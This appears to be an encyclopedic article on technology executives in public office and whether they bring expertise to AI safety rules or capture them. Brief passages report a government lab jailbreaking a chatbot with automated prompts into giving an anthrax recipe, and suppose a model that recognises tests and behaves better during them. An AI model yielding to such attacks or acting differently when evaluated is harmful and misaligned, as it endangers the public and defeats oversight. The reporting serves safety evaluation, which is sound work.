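# Technology executives in public office and their influence on AI rules

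## What counts as formal office and which AI rules are at stake

People who run or invest in technology companies hold public office in many of the countries now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some vote in legislatures or run government departments, and others sit on councils that advise presidents and ministers. Supporters argue that governments need the technical knowledge these people bring. Critics argue that an official with a stake in an AI company will favour rules that suit the company, at the expense of safety.

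On 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, held its first official meeting and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". All but one of the council's first 13 appointees are leading technology executives, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. They include Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds AI models and could face new duties if the report makes a strict finding on model control.

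### Formal office

Formal office is a seat or post that a state or an international body confers by election, appointment or official invitation. A holder's power over AI rules depends first on the office. Legislators vote on law, ministers and senior officials decide policy, and members of advisory councils can only recommend. The holder's ties to industry also matter. A sitting executive runs a company, or holds a senior post in one, while in office. A former executive left the company before or on taking office, but may still own shares in it. The table gives one example of each combination.

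| What the seat can do | Sitting executive | Former executive |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on law | Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek and deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature | Ahn Cheol-soo, founder of the security-software company AhnLab and member of South Korea's National Assembly |
| Decide policy | David Sacks, partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures while White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Emil Michael, US defence undersecretary and once a senior executive at Uber |
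| Advise | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia and member of PCAST | Sergey Brin, former president of Google's parent company Alphabet and member of PCAST |

Real careers fit these categories only loosely. Sacks had an adviser's title, but he signed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which set policy for federal agencies. Liu has a vote on national law, but deputies to the NPC rarely do more than approve what the Communist Party's leaders have already decided. Brin stepped down as president of Alphabet in 2019 but has stayed on its board and among its largest shareholders, so he barely counts as a former executive. Ahn also kept a large holding in AhnLab after leaving its management. Giving up a company post ends a person's duties to the firm, but that person can still gain or lose money from a rule unless they give up their shares too.

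### Lobbying, testimony and other routes

Companies can influence rules in many ways without holding office, most commonly by lobbying. Disclosure guidance from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about certain subjects. The disclosure law, as published by the U.S. Senate, exempts testimony before Congress and what people say while taking part in a federal advisory committee. The advisory committee exemption was still in the U.S. Code in June 2026.

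An executive's seat on an advisory committee can change which disclosure rules cover a request. If a lobbyist for a chip maker asks a White House official to drop a testing requirement, that is a lobbying contact. If the company's chief executive makes the same request as a member of an advisory committee, during its proceedings, the lobbying law does not treat it as one. A separate law on advisory committees then applies, with its own rules on open meetings and public records.

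Testifying before a committee does not count as holding office, because the witness has no part in what the committee does next. Campaign donors may help decide who holds a seat, but they do not hold it themselves. People who move from government into industry are also a separate group. Sheryl Sandberg was chief of staff to the US Treasury Secretary before joining Facebook, and had no technology fortune to protect while in government. The worry about such careers is that officials may go easy on a future employer, while the worry about executives in office concerns a company they run, own or used to work for.

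Unpaid advisers are harder to classify. Under the White House order that created the council, *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (PCAST), members receive no pay but may claim travel expenses. The United Nations Convention against Corruption defines a public official to include people who hold legislative, executive, administrative or judicial office "whether paid or unpaid", and whether their post is permanent or temporary. The convention does not mention advisory councils, so it cannot settle every case. PCAST members hold formal office because the President appoints them by name to a standing body of the state. A businessman who advises a candidate's campaign, even regularly, does not hold formal office.

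A company may lend an engineer to a ministry for a year while still paying the engineer's salary. The engineer holds formal office if the ministry has given them a post, but not if they only visit to explain how a product works. The convention's definition also covers other people who perform a public function, and an engineer on loan who drafts rules under a minister's direction plainly does that. The engineer may not be an executive, but someone who writes the first version of a testing rule can have more effect on it than a legislator who sees it months later.

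The last hard case is a chief executive who attends one meeting. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, joined the US energy secretary and other officials in December 2025 for a roundtable on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that the head of the start-up Radical AI attended and that the companies signed on to work with the Department of Energy. None of this gave anyone formal office, because an official invitation confers office only when it is to join a body, with a continuing role in its work.

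A count of office holders under this definition will miss influence without office, even though a single meeting can matter more than years on a council. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force about a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. Those leaders had access to the President while the White House was setting up its AI policy.

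### Safety provisions

Governments make many rules that affect AI companies, including rules on export licences, tax, copyright and permits for data centres. A safety provision is narrower: it is a rule meant to prevent harm from AI systems. Five types recur in current law:

- **Testing.** The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.
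- **Incident reporting.** A California law of 2025 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident.
- **Content labelling.** Since September 2025 China has required labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video.
- **Outside audit.** New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent audit for bias.
- **Liability.** The European Union's revised product liability directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective software, including AI.

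These provisions burden companies differently. A labelling rule may cost a large developer little and hurt a small rival more, while liability can expose the large developer to claims of unknown size. If an executive in office supports labelling and opposes liability, that position alone does not show whether the executive believes labels work better or is choosing the cheaper rule.

An official can also remove a safety provision through preemption, without changing its text. Preemption means that a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. If Congress preempted state AI laws and put nothing in their place, California's reporting duty would no longer apply, even though California had not repealed it.

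### Where an office holder can act on a rule

A rule passes through several stages, and different offices give access to different stages. The work of the Super Intelligence Force shows most of these stages, although Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

PCAST's report belongs to the agenda stage, when officials decide which problems deserve a rule. The task force has already chosen its three subjects, which leave out, for example, discrimination by AI systems. The council can still influence what follows by describing one danger as urgent and another as remote. It cannot impose anything, but officials who want to act on a risk will find it easier if the President's own advisers have called it urgent.

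The next stage is drafting. Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, will build a system through which AI developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The same article cites a White House account that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Even so, whoever designs the system has to settle details that would decide the strength of any later rule and could remove most of a reporting duty's effect. These include whether a near miss counts as an incident, whether the reporting deadline runs from when a company suspects a breach or when it confirms one, and whether the company must report failures in models it uses only internally.

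At the voting stage, legislators accept, amend or reject a text. Only members of a legislature can vote, so most technology executives in office never take part. Executive orders and voluntary agreements do not require a legislative vote.

Laws tend to use words such as "reasonable" or "adequate" without defining them, so guidance has to explain what they require. That guidance may come from an agency, a standards body or the industry. In the United States, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on knowledge that no agency has, and it would also let companies help define what counts as complying.

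At the last stage, enforcement, officials choose which cases to investigate, how many inspectors to hire and what penalty to seek. A strict rule with no inspectors may restrain companies less than a mild one that an agency enforces regularly.

The stages also differ in how much evidence they leave. Most legislatures record votes, and sometimes enough versions of a draft survive to compare, but a problem that never reached the agenda leaves no text. This affects attribution, which means showing that the office holder, and not something else, caused a rule to change. Attribution is easiest at the vote, where few AI executives take part, and much harder at the agenda and guidance stages, where advisory councils do most of their work.

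### How common these careers are

Business people are common in politics. *The Business Politician*, Kalyanpur's review of the research, puts their share at nearly 30% of United States senators and about 32% of the country's mayors. No comparable count exists for AI executives, but a study of billionaires gives some idea of the scale across countries. *Billionaire Politicians* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2023) traced the offices that the 2,072 people on the 2017 *Forbes* list of billionaires had held or sought up to the end of 2020. It found that 242 of them, or 11.7%, had held or sought formal office, and all but eight of the 242 had obtained a post.

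Few of these people were dabblers. Together they account for 618 offices, counting each electoral term as one, and three-quarters of those were at national level. In direct elections with a billionaire on the ballot, the billionaire won 158 times out of 198. The rate of entry varies enormously by country:

| Country | Billionaires | Held or sought office | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 319 | 116 | 36.4% |
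| France | 38 | 2 | 5.3% |
| United States | 569 | 21 | 3.7% |
| Germany | 118 | 4 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 62 | 2 | 3.2% |
| South Korea | 38 | 1 | 2.6% |
| Japan | 33 | 0 | 0% |

China supplies almost half of the 242. Without it, the rate falls to about 7%. Across all countries, about 29% of billionaires in autocracies had entered politics, against about 5% in democracies. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that the rich in autocracies take office largely to protect their wealth and show loyalty, while those in democracies can get much of what they want through donations, media ownership and personal contacts. If so, the low American figure is a poor measure of American billionaires' influence.

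The study's counting rules also widen the gap between China and the United States. They include seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that passes no laws, but leave out American advisory councils. The study gives Michael Dell, who sat on a president's manufacturing council, as an example of a billionaire it does not count. Dell is now on PCAST, and that seat would not count either. When the researchers added the informal and advisory roles they could find, the count rose by at least 89 billionaires and the overall rate passed 15%. They call this a lower bound because such roles are hard to trace.

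The figures cover every industry, from property to retail, and stop before the current rush to regulate AI. They also exclude executives who are influential but not billionaires. The American numbers have probably risen since then. In a Good Authority article about Trump's choices for his second term, the same researchers listed billionaires picked for the Pentagon, NASA and an embassy, as well as Elon Musk's role in the new Department of Government Efficiency. Their study does not show whether people from some industries are more likely than others to seek office.

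## The argument that executives bring expertise governments lack

Supporters of giving AI executives public office mostly point to the executives' knowledge. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this case on NBC in May 2023. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible," he said, adding that "there's no one in the government who could get it right", Futurism reported. He wanted the companies themselves to set "reasonable boundaries" for AI, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023).

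Schmidt was defending self-regulation, but the same view also supports giving executives seats in government. If only insiders understand the technology, a government that wants to write rules needs their help. By November 2023, Schmidt had come to favour global regulation through bodies modelled on the United Nations' climate panel and its nuclear agency, MeriTalk reported, though he still thought AI was moving past what governments understood. A year later, Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that "the technologists should not be the only ones making these decisions". This position is much easier to defend, and it still gives technologists a part in the decisions.

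Some defenders also see value in people who keep their industry jobs. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) proposes a "Tech Force Reserve", which would let the government use technical talent without interrupting private careers. The proposal concerns technical staff, but a defender of sitting executives could similarly argue that people who leave the industry soon fall behind because AI changes so quickly.

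The full argument has five premises:

1. Good AI rules need knowledge of how models are built and how they fail.
2. Governments lack this knowledge.
3. Company leaders have it.
4. A formal seat passes it on better than other channels do.
5. What the leaders pass on improves the rule.

If all five steps hold, there is expertise transfer, meaning that technical or practical knowledge passes from industry to government and makes a rule better serve the government's own aims. The argument can fail at any step. For example, a government may need knowledge that it could get more cheaply by hiring an engineer.

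### How much a rule-writer needs to know

Some AI rules take technical knowledge to write. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. An official who had never heard of this kind of attack might write a rule requiring models to refuse a fixed list of dangerous questions, which this chatbot could have satisfied.

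Some AI rules require less expertise than others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, repeats a point from earlier work on regulation that regulators must collect more detailed knowledge when a rule is more prescriptive and the industry more complex. A testing rule has to define what counts as a test, while a liability rule can make developers pay for damage and leave them to work out how to prevent it. The case for expert help is therefore strongest for testing and incident reporting, and weaker for liability.

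Technical knowledge also leaves some questions open. An engineer can estimate how often attacks get past a model's safeguards, but the acceptable rate depends on how much risk the public should bear, and executives have no special authority on that question.

### What governments know

Britain has gone furthest in building its own expertise. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and access to leading models before their release. It still cannot match company pay. Its job notice for a *Sub Team Lead*, who would lead a technical team, offers £105,000 to £145,000 a year. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

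The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, said it would need closer to $100 million a year.

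The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that the office has more than 140 staff and that over 40 work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put the two units that handle compliance and advanced models at 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the shortage is worst for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

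Governments are short of experts, but they have some. Schmidt's remark that nobody in government could get AI right came six months before Britain announced its institute, and it is no longer true. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, even the small American centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI.

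Better pay would not give governments access to information that companies keep private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI developers on how much they disclose and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their main models after release. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The New York Times reported that even the British institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it may learn about a company's general methods without seeing the details.

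The United States government has also made little use of the experts it employs. Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked them through export controls, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

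The US centre for AI safety had no permanent leader by November and was still not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House did not give specific answers to questions about the centre, but pointed to PCAST's coming report on AI risk. More outside advice will not solve the problem of an administration ignoring its own testers.

### Executives, investors and engineers

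The term "company leaders" covers people who know quite different things. Engineers who build a model's safeguards know which attacks get through, and safety researchers know what the standard tests miss. A chief executive is more likely to know what a test costs, how long it would delay a release and what the company plans to build next. Investors may be able to compare several companies, but they don't need to have trained a model to do their work. Some executives, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, were researchers before they ran companies.

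Britain's institute has mostly hired people with technical backgrounds. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. His experience is probably most useful for building the organisation, which the institute says it designed "like a startup in the government".

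Chief executives can still tell a government things that its engineers might not. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Sunak told The New York Times that the three said AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security, and that the pace "was surprising even to them". None of them needed a post in the British government to give this warning, which was strategic rather than technical.

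### What a seat adds to other channels

An executive with a seat in government can see a draft early, return to it at later meetings and correct a misunderstanding before it becomes law. But governments can also learn by hiring technical staff, listening to outside evaluators, holding hearings and inviting public comments. Those who argue for giving executives a seat have to show that it works better than these methods or adds something they cannot.

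Hiring has the clearest results. In April 2026 the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also reports the flaws it finds to the companies, which try to fix them, though it cannot force them to. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none from the American centre.

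Outside evaluators can examine evidence that a company keeps from the public. In May 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI speeding up AI research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote. It objected that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and overlooked ways research could speed up substantially.

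METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a confidential supplement from Anthropic, which included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration. It also drew on a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. Anthropic decided what to share, which is a serious limit, but an outside organization still saw confidential evidence and publicly criticized the company's reasoning. A government can use a review like that without appointing anyone from the company to office.

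Hearings put executives in front of lawmakers, but usually for a few hours and in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded their statements for recurring themes. The paper counts industry representatives as "ten of sixteen" participants, which is inconsistent with its total of 21. Its witness list labels eight people simply as tech industry and several others as partly or formerly in the industry.

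In Leach's reading, industry witnesses and senators shared three ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that serves American values and interests. Senators did not always repeat the witnesses' caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

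Leach worked alone and gives examples rather than a count, so the study cannot show that this was typical. The examples do illustrate a weakness of hearings that a seat on a standing council might help with, since a member has more chances to correct a mistake. Hearings can also include witnesses who are not executives. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google, testified at the last of the six.

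Public comments let anyone respond in writing to a proposed federal rule or a request for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence people supply in these comments. They collected 40 sets of proposals and requests on AI from 10 federal agencies, including only those that had led to a government response. After removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and extra attachments, they had 2,664 comments. They used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against more than 100 documents they had labelled by hand.

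The table compares how often six types of commenter cited evidence, with businesses set at 1. The figures are adjusted for comment length and for differences between organisations and topics.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
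| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The small difference between businesses and trade associations on research articles could be due to chance, but the other groups differ clearly from businesses. About 42% of all research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. Businesses did not cite preprints more than other commenters overall, but when they cited their own organisation's research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues describe that last comparison as exploratory.

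These results count against the idea that companies bring regulators most of the evidence, at least in public. They are less informative about whether companies bring the most useful knowledge. A developer may cite nothing when explaining from experience why a proposed test will not work, and an agency may find nothing it can use in a long list of references. Companies may also leave some of the work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The study did not measure whether any citations changed a regulator's mind.

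The same figures could also support giving executives seats, because companies that put little evidence in public comments might say more in private meetings, particularly about trade secrets and plans for future models. But METR's review shows that a company can share confidential evidence with an outsider without its executive holding a seat, and Britain's institute shows that public employees can find important flaws themselves. A seat looks most useful for practical knowledge that a company will not publish and that testing cannot reveal, such as how quickly it could comply with a new reporting rule.

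### Whether the knowledge improves the rule

Executives' knowledge can be useful and still lead to a worse rule. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that the expertise firms offer regulators is tied up with the firms' own interests. An executive might truthfully tell officials that a proposed safety test produces many false alarms, but not mention that the company uses a better test internally. If the officials drop the test without replacing it, they will have weakened the rule based on accurate information. Some critics fear information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they tell regulators, but leaving out one well-chosen fact could have the same effect.

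Officials need some expertise of their own to notice what an executive has left out. This complicates the argument for giving executives seats, because a government that knows very little has the most to gain from their advice but is also the least able to check it. Executives' advice would still be useful to a government with technical staff, who could ask for the underlying data, run the disputed test and tell a minister where the executive was right.

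### What would prove a transfer

Good evidence that an executive brought expertise to office would be a specific technical error in a rule that the executive got corrected, or a workable test that the executive got added. Praise for the executive's contribution or a mention in an official document would not be enough. In a study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues discuss, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

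Suppose a draft rule lets developers show that a model is safe with a single round of tests before release. A council member from an AI company points out that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, a problem that Britain's institute is studying. The agency then requires developers to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. To credit the council member, an investigator would need the drafts from before and after the change, a record of the advice, and confirmation from independent testers that the new requirement catches failures the old one missed. The council member would not deserve credit for the change if the agency's own staff had already proposed it.

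## The argument that executives in office capture safety rules

Besides one-sided advice, critics of executives in office fear regulatory capture, in which an industry steers rules away from the public interest and towards its own. People often make this charge loosely, but a company can get a rule it likes without having captured the regulator.

### What counts as capture

Most accounts start with the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* treated the state as a resource for industry. Governments can ban things, compel them, and take or give money, so industries have good reason to want government support. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase "regulatory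 capture", though readers now closely associate it with the idea. Stigler's claim was too sweeping, and even a broadly admiring essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses.

Later researchers looked more closely at how industries get the rules they want. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews models of revolving doors (people moving between government and industry), lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure. It concentrates on utilities, whose products change far more slowly than AI does.

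In their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for claims of capture. They found that most people who allege capture make little effort to establish a clear causal claim, according to Philip Wallach's review of the book. Their definition covers regulation "in law or application", so companies can capture the enforcement of a strict law without changing its text. It also requires a consistent or repeated shift, which means one concession to a company is weak evidence of capture.

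Carpenter and Moss's test has three parts. The accuser must state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the accuser must give evidence that the industry acted to bring about this shift and that its action plausibly caused it.

By this test, a weak rule that no company sought is a policy failure rather than capture. Hard lobbying by a company does not count as capture either if the change it seeks benefits the public. Carpenter also warns, in work that Tran and colleagues cite, that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a company might weaken one duty in a law without changing the rest.

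### Rewards, information and status

Companies can influence officials by rewarding them, controlling what they know, or leading them to share the industry's outlook. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts about all three methods in 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024).

Rewards for officials include donations, gifts and the prospect of a well-paid job. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. An executive in office who still owns shares in an AI company may have a financial reason to side with the industry even without such rewards.

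Companies can control information by withholding it or by supplying too much. As an example of withholding, one interviewee mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies can also flood officials with technical material, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture. Only one expert raised this tactic, pointing to the many industry comments on a voluntary AI risk framework from the US standards agency. The public comments that Tran and colleagues studied show little sign of it. Holding public office could make withholding more effective, because the executive may see the government's papers while the company's stay private.

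The third kind is often called cultural capture. James Kwak, another legal scholar, described how financial regulators came to identify with the industry they oversaw. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had seen this in AI, but experts in seven interviews worried about the status of AI executives. One said that elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismissed outside experts as old and out of date and claimed that the people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. Eric Schmidt made a similar claim to authority when he said that no one outside the industry could understand what was possible. A government post adds to an executive's status, which may make officials even less likely to question their advice.

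### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives the six most common answers.

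| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Use social standing or a reputation for expertise | 7 |
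| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and relationships | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about industry influence. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. They talked more about the content of policy than about enforcement, since hardly any AI rules were yet in force.

The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often it works. Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they studied only harmful influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. Their list has no separate entry for executives in office. The closest entry is the revolving door, which does not cover executives who take office without leaving their companies. Only a footnote mentions that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable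 capture. The interviews took place before the second Trump administration appointed technology investors and executives to the White House.

Yew and Judge (2025) extend this research in *Anti-Regulatory AI* by examining how companies' own safety measures can affect the law. Companies present their evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies, but describe the science of evaluation as too new to support binding rules. In 2024, for example, Anthropic told California lawmakers that the field's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that making both claims directs governments towards voluntary standards that companies control. They make similar arguments about releasing models openly, which can win exemptions, and about alignment (training a model to behave as intended),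 which can make it less clear who is liable when an automated safety process fails.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these safety measures are useless, and Anthropic may have been right that the science was immature. Their evidence of influence is limited. They note that Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final law exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. Showing that Google caused the exemption would also require evidence about who else wanted it and why lawmakers agreed.

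In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture, including officials owning a stake in a company they regulate. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Ten were high-profile revolving-door cases, and four of those involved officials who kept a stake in a company while in office, two in the United States and two in Britain.

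Those numbers depend heavily on which articles were chosen. Twenty-five came from a collection researchers had made of articles about capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Judging what counts as a mechanism was also hard. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms is broad and includes hyping technology and sponsoring events. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

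### The argument and its weak points

The capture argument starts from the fact that an executive in office stands to gain when a safety rule costs the executive's company less. One objection is that AI companies want different things. A company that releases its models openly may want an exemption that is useless to a rival that keeps its models private. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI*, a theoretical chapter on how industries gain political power, that this kind of division is good for governments. Competing companies would lack the unified strength to overwhelm the political system, and would reveal private information about the technology as they lobbied. But the chapter also describes a model by Callander and Li in which market competition makes it harder for a policymaker to get companies to reveal what they know about potential harms. Division also helps less when only one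 of the rivals has an executive in office, and companies that disagree about open models may still both want to avoid liability for damage.

The executive also needs an opportunity to act on the incentive. Many seats carry little formal power, but the interviews suggest that even an adviser without a vote may be able to capture the rules. Experts named agenda-setting more often than any other channel, and one said that the stage before a draft exists may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like. In Callander's account, governments learn how to regulate a technology by watching people use it, but the industry gains political power as it grows, and by the time officials know what rule they want, they may be too weak to impose it. An advisory seat held early could therefore matter more than a vote held later.

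Having an incentive and an opportunity does not prove that an executive used the office for the company, and an executive's motives are harder to establish than their requests. Executives may step aside from decisions that affect their firms, or sincerely want strong rules. One policy analyst told Wei and colleagues that some companies could be fully "on board" with making public health and safety a priority. Critics can reply that even sincere executives may oppose useful rules, because someone who has spent years building AI products may see a costly safety test as pointless. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires the industry to have acted. If a minister already held the industry's views and no company did anything to encourage them, the result could be bad policy without being capture.

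The hardest step in the argument is showing that executives in office cause light rules. An elected government may already want such rules and appoint executives because they agree. Removing the executive would then change little, because the government could appoint someone else with the same views. Still, a general preference for light rules leaves many details for office holders to decide. That preference would not explain, for example, an exemption that fit one company's product. Companies may also have helped form the government's preference through donations or lobbying before the election. That could also be capture, but the executive's appointment would not have caused it.

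Finally, the change has to harm the public interest, and people disagree about what that is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation or competitiveness, which can conflict with that goal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over damage caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball presents this as a way to hold developers to a higher standard of care, but a critic might object that it lets the industry escape liability by choosing its own inspectors.

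One way to handle such disputes is to judge a rule by its stated aim. If a law's stated purpose is to find dangerous faults before release, moving the tests to after release defeats that purpose, even if the change has other benefits. This works less well when the government changes the aim along with the rule. An investigator should then judge the change by both the old and new aims, and say which conclusions depend on which aim is used.

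### When stricter rules help companies

Capture can also make rules stricter. A large company may welcome an expensive requirement if smaller rivals cannot afford to meet it. Such a rule may still do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. The financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close or merge.

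Some writers expect the same in AI. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that the field has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that captured safety rules could cause, and criticises several proposed remedies. *Law Proofing the Future* goes further, treating the entrenchment of established firms as a recurring result of laws written for new technologies. Callander argues that the first companies in a market can also lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, which pushes later entrants to copy it. These arguments are about what could happen, and none measures how often safety rules have shut out AI companies.

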